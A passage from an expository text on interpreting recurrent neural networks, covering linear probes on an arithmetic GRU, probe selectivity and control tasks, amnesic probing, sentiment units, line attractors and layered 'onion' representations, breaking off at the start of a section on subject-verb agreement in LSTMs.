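| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − | +, −, − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − | +, −, − |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + | +, −, − |
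| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + | +, −, − |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − | +, − |
| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − | +, − |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | − | +, − |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − | + |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | + | none |

After "3", the recursive strategy holds −1 (2 − 3) and the cumulative strategy holds 6 (5 − 2 + 3), though both finish with −1.

### Turning each strategy into a test

The two strategies give the same answer for every expression, so correct outputs cannot show which one a network follows. But they require different contents in memory at intermediate steps, which a researcher can look for. Each column of numbers in the table lists the targets, one for every symbol. An ordinary program can produce such lists for thousands of expressions.

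For each list, Hupkes and colleagues kept the GRU fixed and trained a linear probe, which estimates the target as a weighted sum of the 15 units plus a constant, with the same weights at every step. They chose a linear probe so that it would only read out what the state contains and not do the arithmetic itself. They had first looked at units one by one and found two that changed sharply whenever the current sign flipped, but they could not tell from this whether the network was computing the sign. A probe can also find a variable that is spread over many units.

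On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative strategy's running total and 0.52 with the recursive strategy's current result. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates shared about 90 per cent of their variation with the first and 27 per cent with the second. A separate probe recovered the cumulative strategy's current sign with 0.98 to 1.0 accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly approximates the cumulative strategy and probably doesn't keep a full stack of intermediate results.

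The correlation of 0.52 is not evidence of partial recursion, because the two targets often have the same value. In ((5 − 2) + 3), for example, they are equal at every step. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a probe whose estimates were always half the true total would still have a correlation of 1.

The good fit of the running total is weaker evidence for the cumulative strategy than it looks, because any network that answers every expression correctly has to retain the total in some form, whatever its algorithm. Suppose a network has read "(5 − ((2 − 3" and the rest is ") + 0))". The right answer is 6, which is the running total, so the state must contain enough information to produce it. A recursive memory also contains enough, since the stored 5 and the current −1 give 5 − (−1) = 6. But the success of a linear probe does favour the cumulative strategy. Getting the total from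 a recursive memory like the one in the table requires adding or subtracting the stored numbers according to the stored operators, which no fixed weighted sum can do.

The poor fit of the recursive target is more informative. After "(4 − ((1 − 3", the running total is again 6 and the saved signs are the same as after "(5 − ((2 − 3", so every continuation gives the same answer for both. But the value inside the inner bracket is −2 in the first and −1 in the second. The recursive strategy has to keep that difference, while the cumulative strategy loses it. If the GRU has lost it too, it cannot be following the recursive strategy under any state map. Inferring this loss from the poor fit assumes that a linear probe would have found the value if the network had kept it.

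### Where the cumulative strategy fits badly

In a left-branching expression, such as (((8 − 5) + 7) − 2), each number after the second is combined with the result of a bracket that has already closed. In a right-branching one, such as (8 − (5 + (7 − 2))), a new bracket opens after each operator except the last. The probes for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones.

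The strategy predicts the reverse. In a right-branching expression, all the brackets close at the end, after the last number, so the saved signs are never needed. In a left-branching expression, the strategy has to restore a sign after every bracket. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, which may explain part of the mismatch, because the probe is meant to recover the correct running total and cannot do so if the network has the wrong one. Even so, the strategy does not explain why the network does worse on these expressions.

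The excellent fit on left-branching expressions does little to support the cumulative strategy over the recursive one, because both strategies store the same numbers throughout these expressions. Only other expressions can distinguish the two, and the fit is poor on right-branching ones, where the strategies differ most.

Hupkes and colleagues did not establish the cause. One possibility is that the network relied mostly on the latest operator to decide whether to add or subtract. That would work well for left-branching expressions, where the choice depends only on the latest operator, but badly for right-branching ones. There, the choice depends on whether the number of minus signs so far is odd, which is the parity problem again.

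The probe's estimates also changed too smoothly. The running total should jump when a number arrives and stay the same at brackets and operators, but the estimates changed at every symbol. This breaks the state map's condition that an opening bracket must leave the decoded total unchanged, so the symbolic description is an approximation. Hupkes and colleagues suggest refining it so that the network takes in each number over several steps. A GRU could easily work this way because its update gates can be partly open.

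### Zednik's questions

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the arithmetic study to show where probes fit among Marr's three levels of analysis. Zednik restates the levels as questions about what a system does and why, how it does it, and where the steps take place. He takes "where" to mean physical hardware, but his argument applies equally to units and gates.

He counts probes as a way of answering "how" questions, because they can trace a program as a series of states that carry information. He contrasts them with feature detectors, units that respond to one recognisable feature and influence the output. For example, in a network that generates pictures of churches, researchers found units for trees, and switching these units off removed trees from the pictures. Finding such units helps answer "where" questions as well as "how" questions. A probe can find information that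 no small group of units holds, but it locates that information only somewhere in the state.

Zednik's other complaint is that a probe's output gives no obvious way to change what the network does. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had used probes to guide changes to the state of an LSTM that was tracking subject-verb agreement, but the arithmetic study includes no such intervention. Researchers also need to know beforehand which programs the network might be running. The figures of 0.95 and 0.52 compare two candidates, and an untested third might fit better than either.

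Hupkes and colleagues also trained a tree-shaped network whose algorithm was known in advance, because it receives the bracket structure as part of its input and has to combine numbers from the innermost bracket outwards. It had only two dimensions, so they could plot what its weights did. The weights move the left and right numbers onto two nearly perpendicular lines. The network then adds the results to a contribution from the operator and passes the sum through a squashing function. With the recurrent networks, they first had to find out which operations took place.

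### What the probe itself can learn

A powerful enough probe, like a contrived state map, can do the task itself, so a high score may be weak evidence about the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model built from two layers of LSTMs that read in both directions, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

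For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels follow no grammar, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
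|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one can memorise nearly arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that a baseline is needed but argues that control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the network's states, which penalises labels that are hard to extract. It reports that this works without adjusting the probe's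 size.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong result. Its method, which puts the probing question to a language model as a prompt, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe.

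This objection hardly applies to the arithmetic study, because the probe for the running total has only 15 weights and one constant, far too few to memorise the totals of 5,000 expressions.

### Probes on untrained networks

A small probe can still succeed for reasons unrelated to the network's training. Hewitt and Liang also ran a linear probe on an LSTM with random weights that received ELMo's word embeddings, and the probe labelled 96.3 per cent of the words correctly, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random LSTM and 31.4 for the trained layer.

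*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why this happens. A random network with enough units computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth variable. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units.

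Another proposed test is to predict the activations from the variable as well. With 1,024 units, the two coordinates accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the random network's activations and 99 per cent in a trained network whose weights had been kept small. When the weights weren't kept small, the figure for the trained network was 78 per cent. Other tests check whether the variable dominates the largest directions of variation and whether a probe still works under new conditions. A network that stores a variable faithfully along a curve would fail these tests, so a low score doesn't show that the variable is missing. The experiments cover only this simulation and vision models, so they don't show how quickly a random recurrent network reaches the same point. The arithmetic GRU has only 15 units, which leaves less room for accidental readouts, but running the same probes on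 an untrained GRU would be a better check than counting units.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. The arithmetic study did part of this by testing two possible strategies against each other.

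Like linear state maps, linear probes can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a non-linear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than linear ones. This possibility weakens the inference from the poor fit of the recursive target. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports results suggesting that the problem may apply to GRUs in particular. Linear probes trained to recover each number in a short sequence from a network's final hidden state were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate for some positions in GRUs and LSTMs.

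Allowing non-linear probes brings back the first problem, because a flexible probe may compute the answer itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) looks for a principled limit on which non-linear probes to allow, based on the fact that two networks can carry out the same computation with differently arranged hidden coordinates. For the arithmetic GRU, a modest check would be to train slightly more flexible probes for both strategies and see whether the gap between them closes.

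### Variables the task does not need

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if it does, the network may not use the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this by training networks on tasks where a chosen property could not help.

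The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. A probe of a bidirectional LSTM trained on this set identified the tense of new sentences 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.4 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of text with mixed tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, the probe's accuracy on the two networks fell to 62.9 and 63.9 per cent, still well above chance.

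In a second experiment, the network saw two strings of letters and had only to judge whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe detected whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, even though the letter had no bearing on the answer. When they varied the network's size from 10 to 600 units, its accuracy on the task hardly changed, but the smaller networks retained less information about the *c*.

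The running total in the arithmetic study is unlikely to be unused information of this kind, because the network is small and the total is the answer at the end of the expression. The result for the current sign is more open to this objection, because a sign could be readable from the state without controlling whether the network adds or subtracts. Ravichander and colleagues also note that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one, which supports giving more weight to the recursive strategy's failure.

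### Removing what the probe found

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can delete it from the state and see whether performance suffers. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. To delete information about a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the state's component along the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated these steps until no linear classifier could predict the property.

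The procedure risks deleting much other information too. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on the transformer BERT and compared each deletion with the removal of the same number of random directions. They also tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average state and the average of the rest. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.12 per cent before any deletion.

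| Property deleted | Method | Accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | Repeated classifiers | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Fine part of speech | Repeated classifiers | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Coarse part of speech | Repeated classifiers | 72.95 | 90.21 |
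| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 86.87 | 94.05 |

Deleting the 779 directions found by repeated classifiers cut BERT's accuracy on grammatical relations to 8.74 per cent. Deleting 779 random directions did even more damage, so the drop does not show that BERT depends on those relations. Mean projection removed only 41 directions and caused a smaller loss. Deleting 41 random directions had almost no effect, so that loss can be attributed to removing information about grammatical relations. A third method, LEACE, gave similar results. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels after mean projection, accuracy recovered fully, as expected if the method had removed little else.

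Better deletion still leaves some difficulties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes between an intervention's completeness, meaning that the network cannot recover the property from what remains, and its selectivity, meaning that correlated properties survive. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that if deleting either of two properties has the same effect on behaviour, the experiment cannot show which one the network uses.

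The arithmetic GRU illustrates this last problem. Suppose a researcher raises the decoded total from 6 to 9 after "(5 − ((2 − 3" and the final answer rises from −1 to 2. This would show that the network uses the total, but a recursive network could respond in the same way, because changing its stored 5 to 8 has the same effect. To better distinguish the two strategies, the researcher could try to copy only the value of the inner bracket, −2, from the run that began "(4 − ((1 − 3" into this one. Under the recursive strategy, the answer should change from −1 to 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0. A network that follows the cumulative strategy has no such value to copy.

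## Is a remembered value held in a unit, a direction or a pattern of change?

To copy a stored value from one run into another, a researcher has to know what form the value takes in the network's state. After "(5 − ((2 − 3", the running total of the cumulative strategy is 6. A single unit could hold that 6, or it could be spread across all 15 units, so that only a weighted sum of their values gives 6. The units could also pass it back and forth, so that each unit's value keeps changing while the overall pattern persists. The total could also share its units with other values at different scales, as tens and ones share a decimal numeral. A method designed to find one of these forms can easily miss another.

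### Single units

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text according to the value of one cell at a time. One cell's value is high at the start of each line and falls slowly with every character until the next newline. Other cells switch on inside quotation marks or comments, and the value of another rises as the code is indented more deeply.

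These cells suggest that the network carries out specific algorithms, such as counting the characters in a line or remembering that a quotation is open. The quote cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training never sent error signals back more than 100 characters. The network had therefore learned something that generalised beyond the lengths it was trained on. Behavioural evidence also supports the counting claim. Lines in *War and Peace* are about 70 characters long, and the LSTM predicted newlines much better than a model that could see only the last 20 characters.

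Karpathy estimated that only about 5 per cent of the cells did something interpretable. Colouring the text shows only what a cell's value correlates with, and other cells might serve the same function. A direct test would be to set the line-length cell, midway through a line, to the value it usually has near the end. If the network relies on this cell, it should become more likely to predict a newline.

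Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, read one byte at a time, without labels marking which were favourable. They then trained a classifier to predict from the final cell state whether a film review was positive, and found that one unit mattered far more than the rest. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. During text generation, the network wrote favourable reviews when they fixed the unit at 1 and mostly complaints when they fixed it at −1.

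Radford and colleagues concluded that the value of one unit, the sentiment unit, contains almost everything the network retains about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this on the same trained network by training classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

| Reviews | All units (%) | Without the sentiment unit (%) | Sentiment unit alone (%) |
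|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon (products) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the Stanford reviews, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. The network therefore holds a good deal of information about sentiment outside that unit.

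This doesn't contradict the experiment with generated text. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input only after the network had read the review with the unit intact. At every step, the recurrent weights can pass the unit's hidden value to all the other units, so many of them may hold traces of it. To test whether the network needs the unit, they would have had to fix it at zero during reading, as in the ablations described earlier. The comparison with 100 random units also favors the random units, because a classifier with 100 inputs can add up many weak signals.

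In another experiment, Radford and colleagues added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford review, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. One word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten words brought accuracy down to 50.30 per cent. The network is better described as estimating the tone of the text it has just read, which is what it needs to predict the next few characters, than as keeping a total for the whole review. If the final state held such a total, one more word should not have outweighed the rest so often. Radford and colleagues call the unit an estimate of "local sentiment".

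### Directions

A unit is one coordinate of the state, and in some recurrent networks the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Without the tanh, the simple recurrent network becomes an affine recurrence:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b, \qquad y_t = E h_t$$

Let $A$ be any invertible matrix and define a new state $h' = Ah$. Multiplying the update by $A$, and inserting $A^{-1}A$ (which changes nothing) in front of the old state, gives

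$$h'_t = (A W A^{-1})\,h'_{t-1} + (A V)\,x_t + A b$$

This is another affine recurrence, with $W' = AWA^{-1}$, $V' = AV$ and $b' = Ab$. If its output matrix is $E' = EA^{-1}$, its outputs are $EA^{-1}Ah_t = Eh_t$, so the two networks give the same outputs for every input, although each unit may now hold something different.

For example, the toy sentiment network described earlier could store its two counts or their total and difference. The matrix that turns the first version into the second is

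$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An approving word now adds (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), and a disapproving word adds (1, −1) instead of (0, 1). No experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, attribute the meaningless appearance of small trained networks' weights to random initialization, which in effect applies a random change of coordinates to the hidden state. They undo this change by looking for coordinates in which the parts of the state interact as little as possible. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fall into four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. The clusters correspond to the four combinations of two bits, the output digit and the carry, but the task does not require the sides of the parallelogram to line up with individual units.

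Elementwise functions such as tanh remove most of this freedom. Suppose $h' = Ah$ and the new network must also apply tanh to each of its units separately. If $a_j$ is the sum that old unit $j$ receives before the tanh, new unit $i$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_j A_{ij} \tanh(a_j) = \tanh\Big(\sum_j B_{ij}\, a_j\Big)$$

for some weights $B_{ij}$. Let one $a_j$ grow very large while the others stay at 0. The left side approaches $A_{ij}$. The right side approaches 1 or −1, or stays at 0 if $B_{ij}$ is 0. Every entry of $A$ is therefore 1, −1 or 0. If a row had two entries other than 0, large sums with suitable signs would take the left side to 2, which no tanh can reach. So each new unit is one of the old units, possibly with its sign reversed. The only changes of coordinates left are reordering the units and flipping their signs.

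The gates of an LSTM rule out mixing for another reason. Suppose two cells hold 0.8 and 0.6, and their forget gates are at 1 and 0. The sum of the cells drops from 1.4 to 0.8. With the same gates, cells holding 0.6 and 0.8 would have a sum that drops from 1.4 to 0.6. The old sum and the gates do not determine the new sum, so a single cell with one forget gate could not hold the sum. A unit's sign can still be flipped, because negating its candidate negates its cell and hidden values, and negating the weights that read the unit cancels the change.

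Signs vary between trained networks. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the review network, it also developed a sentiment unit, but with positive and negative reversed.

A unit in an LSTM is therefore less arbitrary than a unit in an affine recurrence, so it is more reasonable to ask what it does. But an LSTM may still spread a variable over many units, since the next step can use it just as easily in that form. The argument holds only if the sums $a_j$ vary widely. Near 0 the tanh is almost a straight line (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so a simple recurrent network whose activity stays small is nearly affine, and its units are almost as arbitrary as those in an affine recurrence.

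A researcher can test whether a variable is held in one unit or in a direction across many by comparing the best single unit with a linear probe that reads all the units, then repeating the comparison after a random rotation of the states. The rotation doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. The best single unit should do much worse after the rotation if one unit held the variable, and about as well as before if the variable was spread over many. The gap of 0.58 points between the sentiment unit and the full state on IMDB suggests that sentiment lies close to one unit's axis. In the same-or-different network described earlier, the variable appeared only after a rotation.

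Finding a direction that tracks a variable supports the claim that the next step can obtain the variable from one weighted sum of the units' activations. Checking units one at a time can miss such a variable, because each unit may be only weakly related to it. Searching for directions also finds single units, since each unit is a direction, but it doesn't by itself show how many units are involved.

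### How long a pattern lasts

A direction indicates where a value can be read at one moment. To explain memory, we also need to know why the value is still there later. The standard approach starts with a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so that $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$. Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the network:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\, \Delta h_{t-1} + K x_t$$

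Here $\Delta h$ is the difference between the state and the fixed point. The entry of $J$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the ratio of the change in unit $i$ at the next step to the small change in unit $j$ now that causes it, and $K$ gives the immediate effect of the input. Replacing the network with this rule is called linearisation.

An eigenvector of $J$ is a pattern of activity that $J$ only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps without input, a pattern with an eigenvalue between 0 and 1 has shrunk to $\lambda^k$ of its original size. Exponential decay with a memory time of $\tau$ steps leaves $e^{-k/\tau}$. Setting the two equal gives

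$$\lambda^k = e^{-k/\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\lambda = -\frac{1}{\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{1}{|\ln \lambda|}$$

The memory time is the number of steps after which about 37 per cent of the pattern remains. It is about 9.5 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and about 99.5 for an eigenvalue of 0.99. If the eigenvalue is exactly 1, the pattern never decays. A negative eigenvalue also flips the pattern as it shrinks, and a complex one rotates it. In both cases, the eigenvalue's absolute value determines the memory time.

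Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as fully open when its value was above 0.9, and some forget gates were above that almost all the time. But by the formula, a cell whose forget gate stayed at 0.9 would lose nine-tenths of its content in 22 characters. To hold a quotation for 230 characters, the quote cell must have had a forget gate much closer to 1, or other units must have kept refreshing its content.

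Two units are enough to show how refreshing works. Suppose each unit keeps 0.5 of its own value at every step and receives 0.49 of the other's:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.49 \\ 0.49 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both units start at 1, both are at 0.99 after one step, so the shared pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.99. If one starts at 1 and the other at −1, they fall to 0.01 and −0.01, so this pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The sum of the two values therefore lasts for about 100 steps, while their difference disappears almost immediately. Each unit alone would have a memory time of 1.4 steps, so a researcher who looked only at how much of its own value each unit keeps would conclude that the network has almost no memory. Fixing either unit at zero would destroy the memory, which might wrongly suggest that this unit alone held the value.

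Eigenvalues also don't depend on the choice of coordinates, since $AJA^{-1}$ has the same eigenvalues as $J$. Memory times are therefore a property of the network even where single units are arbitrary.

A probe may be able to read a value along a direction even if the network doesn't use that direction to carry the value forward. To test whether it does, a researcher can push the state along the direction, feed the network neutral input and see whether the push persists. In the pair of units, a probe could read the difference between the two units right after an input arrived, but a push along that direction would disappear in a step or two.

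### Sentiment along a line

A line attractor is a line of fixed points that nearby states decay toward. A network with one can remember a number as the position of its state on the line, because the eigenvalue along the line is close to 1 and the state stays where it is.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found approximate line attractors in networks trained to decide whether a review was positive. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and one other gated design on three sets of reviews. Starting from states each network had visited while processing reviews, they used gradient descent to find nearby states that barely changed after a step with zero input. They found about 500 of these approximate fixed points per network.

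In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the fixed points lay along a curve nearly parallel to the direction the output layer reads. The slowest pattern of change had a memory time of about 1,000 words, and the next two had memory times of about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by its end the slowest pattern retains about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the next two each retain about 17 per cent. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

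This suggests that the network gives each word a positive or negative score and keeps a running total, which the state map reads from the position on the line. Unlike the review-writing network, these networks had to classify the whole text, which may be why they keep a total instead of tracking the latest tone.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the linear approximation's prediction was off by about 10 per cent for one step. Over many steps, the errors built up until the linear and actual states diverged, and a linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The line is therefore a good qualitative description of how the network remembers, but the linear equations can't replace the network. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent less accurate than the LSTM, so a linear algorithm can achieve most of the LSTM's accuracy.

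Counting words explains most of the accuracy. A model that adds up one score per word and ignores word order reached 93.37 per cent on Yelp, compared with 95.05 per cent for the LSTM and 95.84 per cent for the GRU. On IMDB it did better than all four recurrent networks.

The same account extends to more than two categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies fixed-point analysis to networks that sort users' requests by purpose. It explains that with $N$ categories the fixed points form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The number of dimensions makes sense at the algorithmic level, because a choice among $N$ categories depends only on how far each is ahead of the others, which takes $N-1$ numbers to describe.

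Looking for fixed points with the input set to zero can also mislead. Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained networks whose activity settles at a single fixed point without input but circles between several regions where it changes slowly when the input is random noise (*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, 2025). The fixed point alone would suggest that these networks can't store anything for long.

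### What "not" does to the line

A running total can't distinguish "not bad" from "bad not". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review, and the accuracy of their GRU fell by about 4 per cent, to nearly that of the model that ignores word order. The network's advantage over that model therefore had to come from combinations of words.

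They first trained networks on an artificial language in which one word doubles the score of the next word and another reverses the scores of the next four. Both words moved the state off the line instead of along it, the doubling word for one step and the reversing word for four. While the state was off the line, the next word had a different effect on the total.

In the GRU trained on Yelp, the 10,000 most common words were tested for how much each changed the network's sensitivity to whatever came next. The words with the largest effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". They moved the state within a plane at right angles to the line, and this plane accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variation in their effects. Words that negate were on one side of the plane and words that emphasise were on the other. The state then drifted back to the line, with average memory times of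 2.6 words in one direction of the plane and 4.3 in the other.

A simplified version of this algorithm has two variables, a total $s$ and a modifier $m$:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \beta(x_t) + m_{t-1}\,\gamma(x_t)$$

Here $\beta$ is a word's ordinary score and $\gamma$ is how much the modifier changes it. Suppose "bad" has $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma = 2$, and "not" sets $m$ to 1. "Bad" then subtracts 1 from the total by itself but adds 1 immediately after "not". The effect of "not" fades gradually. With a memory time of 4.3 words, $m$ falls to one half in about three words, when "bad" would leave the total unchanged.

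To test whether the plane matters, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in that plane at every step. The network still accumulated scores but no longer responded properly to modifiers. This is stronger evidence than the match between the line and the total, because the intervention disrupted one part of the proposed algorithm and left the other intact.

They also turned the algorithm into a separate model, which adds up word scores and lets modifiers change the scores of the words that follow, with an effect that decays. Its accuracy on Yelp was 95.63 per cent, compared with 93.57 per cent for their model without modifiers and 95.84 per cent for the GRU, so it closed about 90 per cent of the gap between those two. The model's form came from measurements inside the network, so the case that the GRU works in the same way doesn't depend on similar accuracy alone.

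Common methods would have missed the effect of the modifier "not". Researchers often start with the directions in which the state varies most, but the top two did not capture the movements "not" caused. Looking for long memory times would not have helped either, because the effect of a negation is meant to fade within a few words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the plane only because they looked for changes in how the network processes the next word.

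The same measurements explain why the last words of a review count for more. A word's effect on the output is large at first and takes about 50 words to settle to its lasting value. Adding 50 blank inputs removed this bias but changed the test result for only about 20 reviews. The bias is much weaker than in the review-writing network, where a single added word could reverse the verdict on a short review.

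### Values stored by scale

A weighted sum can recover a value stored in a unit, a direction or a line attractor. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that this is not true of some GRUs they trained to read a sequence of symbols and then repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored all the positions in the sequence in the same directions at different magnitudes, whereas the researchers had expected each position to have its own set of directions. They call this an onion, because each position is a layer.

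A network with one unit and two symbols shows why a linear method fails here. In this example, "a" counts as 1, "b" counts as −1, and the state is the first symbol's value plus one-tenth of the second's.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| a, a | 1.1 |
| a, b | 0.9 |
| b, a | −0.9 |
| b, b | −1.1 |

The sign of the state gives the first symbol. The second symbol is "a" when the state is 1.1 or −0.9 and "b" when it is 0.9 or −1.1. No single threshold separates the two cases, and the best one is right for only three of the four sequences. To read the second symbol, the network has to identify the first, subtract its contribution and take the sign of what remains. The recording unit discussed earlier, which stored its inputs as digits in base three, uses a longer code of the same kind.

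More units don't remove the difficulty if every position uses the same directions. Any set of directions that contains the second symbol also contains the first, so copying that part of the state from another run transfers both. A linear interchange intervention would then fail even if the network stores the symbol at each position separately and uses it exactly as the algorithm requires. Csordás and colleagues point out that causal analyses typically intervene only on linear representations.

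This result is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks store all concepts as directions. The counterexample is limited because the larger networks, with 128, 512 and 1,024 units, did learn a separate set of directions for each position. A likely reason for the difference is that a network with few units may not have enough directions for every position and has to reuse them. Even in the larger networks, finding separate directions did not rule out a mechanism based on layers.

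At the algorithmic level, both kinds of network store an ordered list and read it back. A network that stores items in separate directions can retrieve any position with one weighted sum. When the list is stored in layers, the outermost symbol is easy to read, but the network must remove the outer symbols to reach the others. This is no disadvantage for repeating the list in order, but it would make it harder to report the third symbol on request.

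Adding noise to the state could distinguish a layered code from one that uses separate directions. In the example above, noise of up to ±0.2 can change the second symbol but never the first. As the noise increases, a layered code should therefore lose its smallest layers first, while a code with separate directions of similar size should lose all positions at about the same rate. A non-linear probe could also recover the layers, subject to the earlier caution about flexible probes.

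The evidence against the arithmetic GRU using the recursive strategy came from a linear probe. The GRU had only 15 units, far fewer than the smallest networks in this study. A recursive network with so few units might store the results of its open brackets at different scales, which the probe could not separate. This is only a possibility, because arithmetic is a different task from repeating a list.

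## How does an LSTM carry a noun's number to the verb?

Researchers have traced how a trained LSTM carries the subject's number to the verb. Two groups studied the same two-layer network, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on English Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues looked for individual units that hold the subject's number, while Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes on whole layers. The two studies give similar accounts of how the network stores the number but differ on what goes wrong when it gives the wrong verb form a higher probability.

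### What the task requires

An algorithm can choose between "greets" and "greet" after "the boy near the cars" by keeping two variables: $n$, the subject's number, and $d$, whether that subject's verb is still to come.

1. At a subject, set $n$ to its number and $d$ to 1.
2. While $d$ is 1, leave $n$ unchanged, whatever other nouns arrive.
3. When the verb is due, prefer the form that matches $n$, and then set $d$ to 0.

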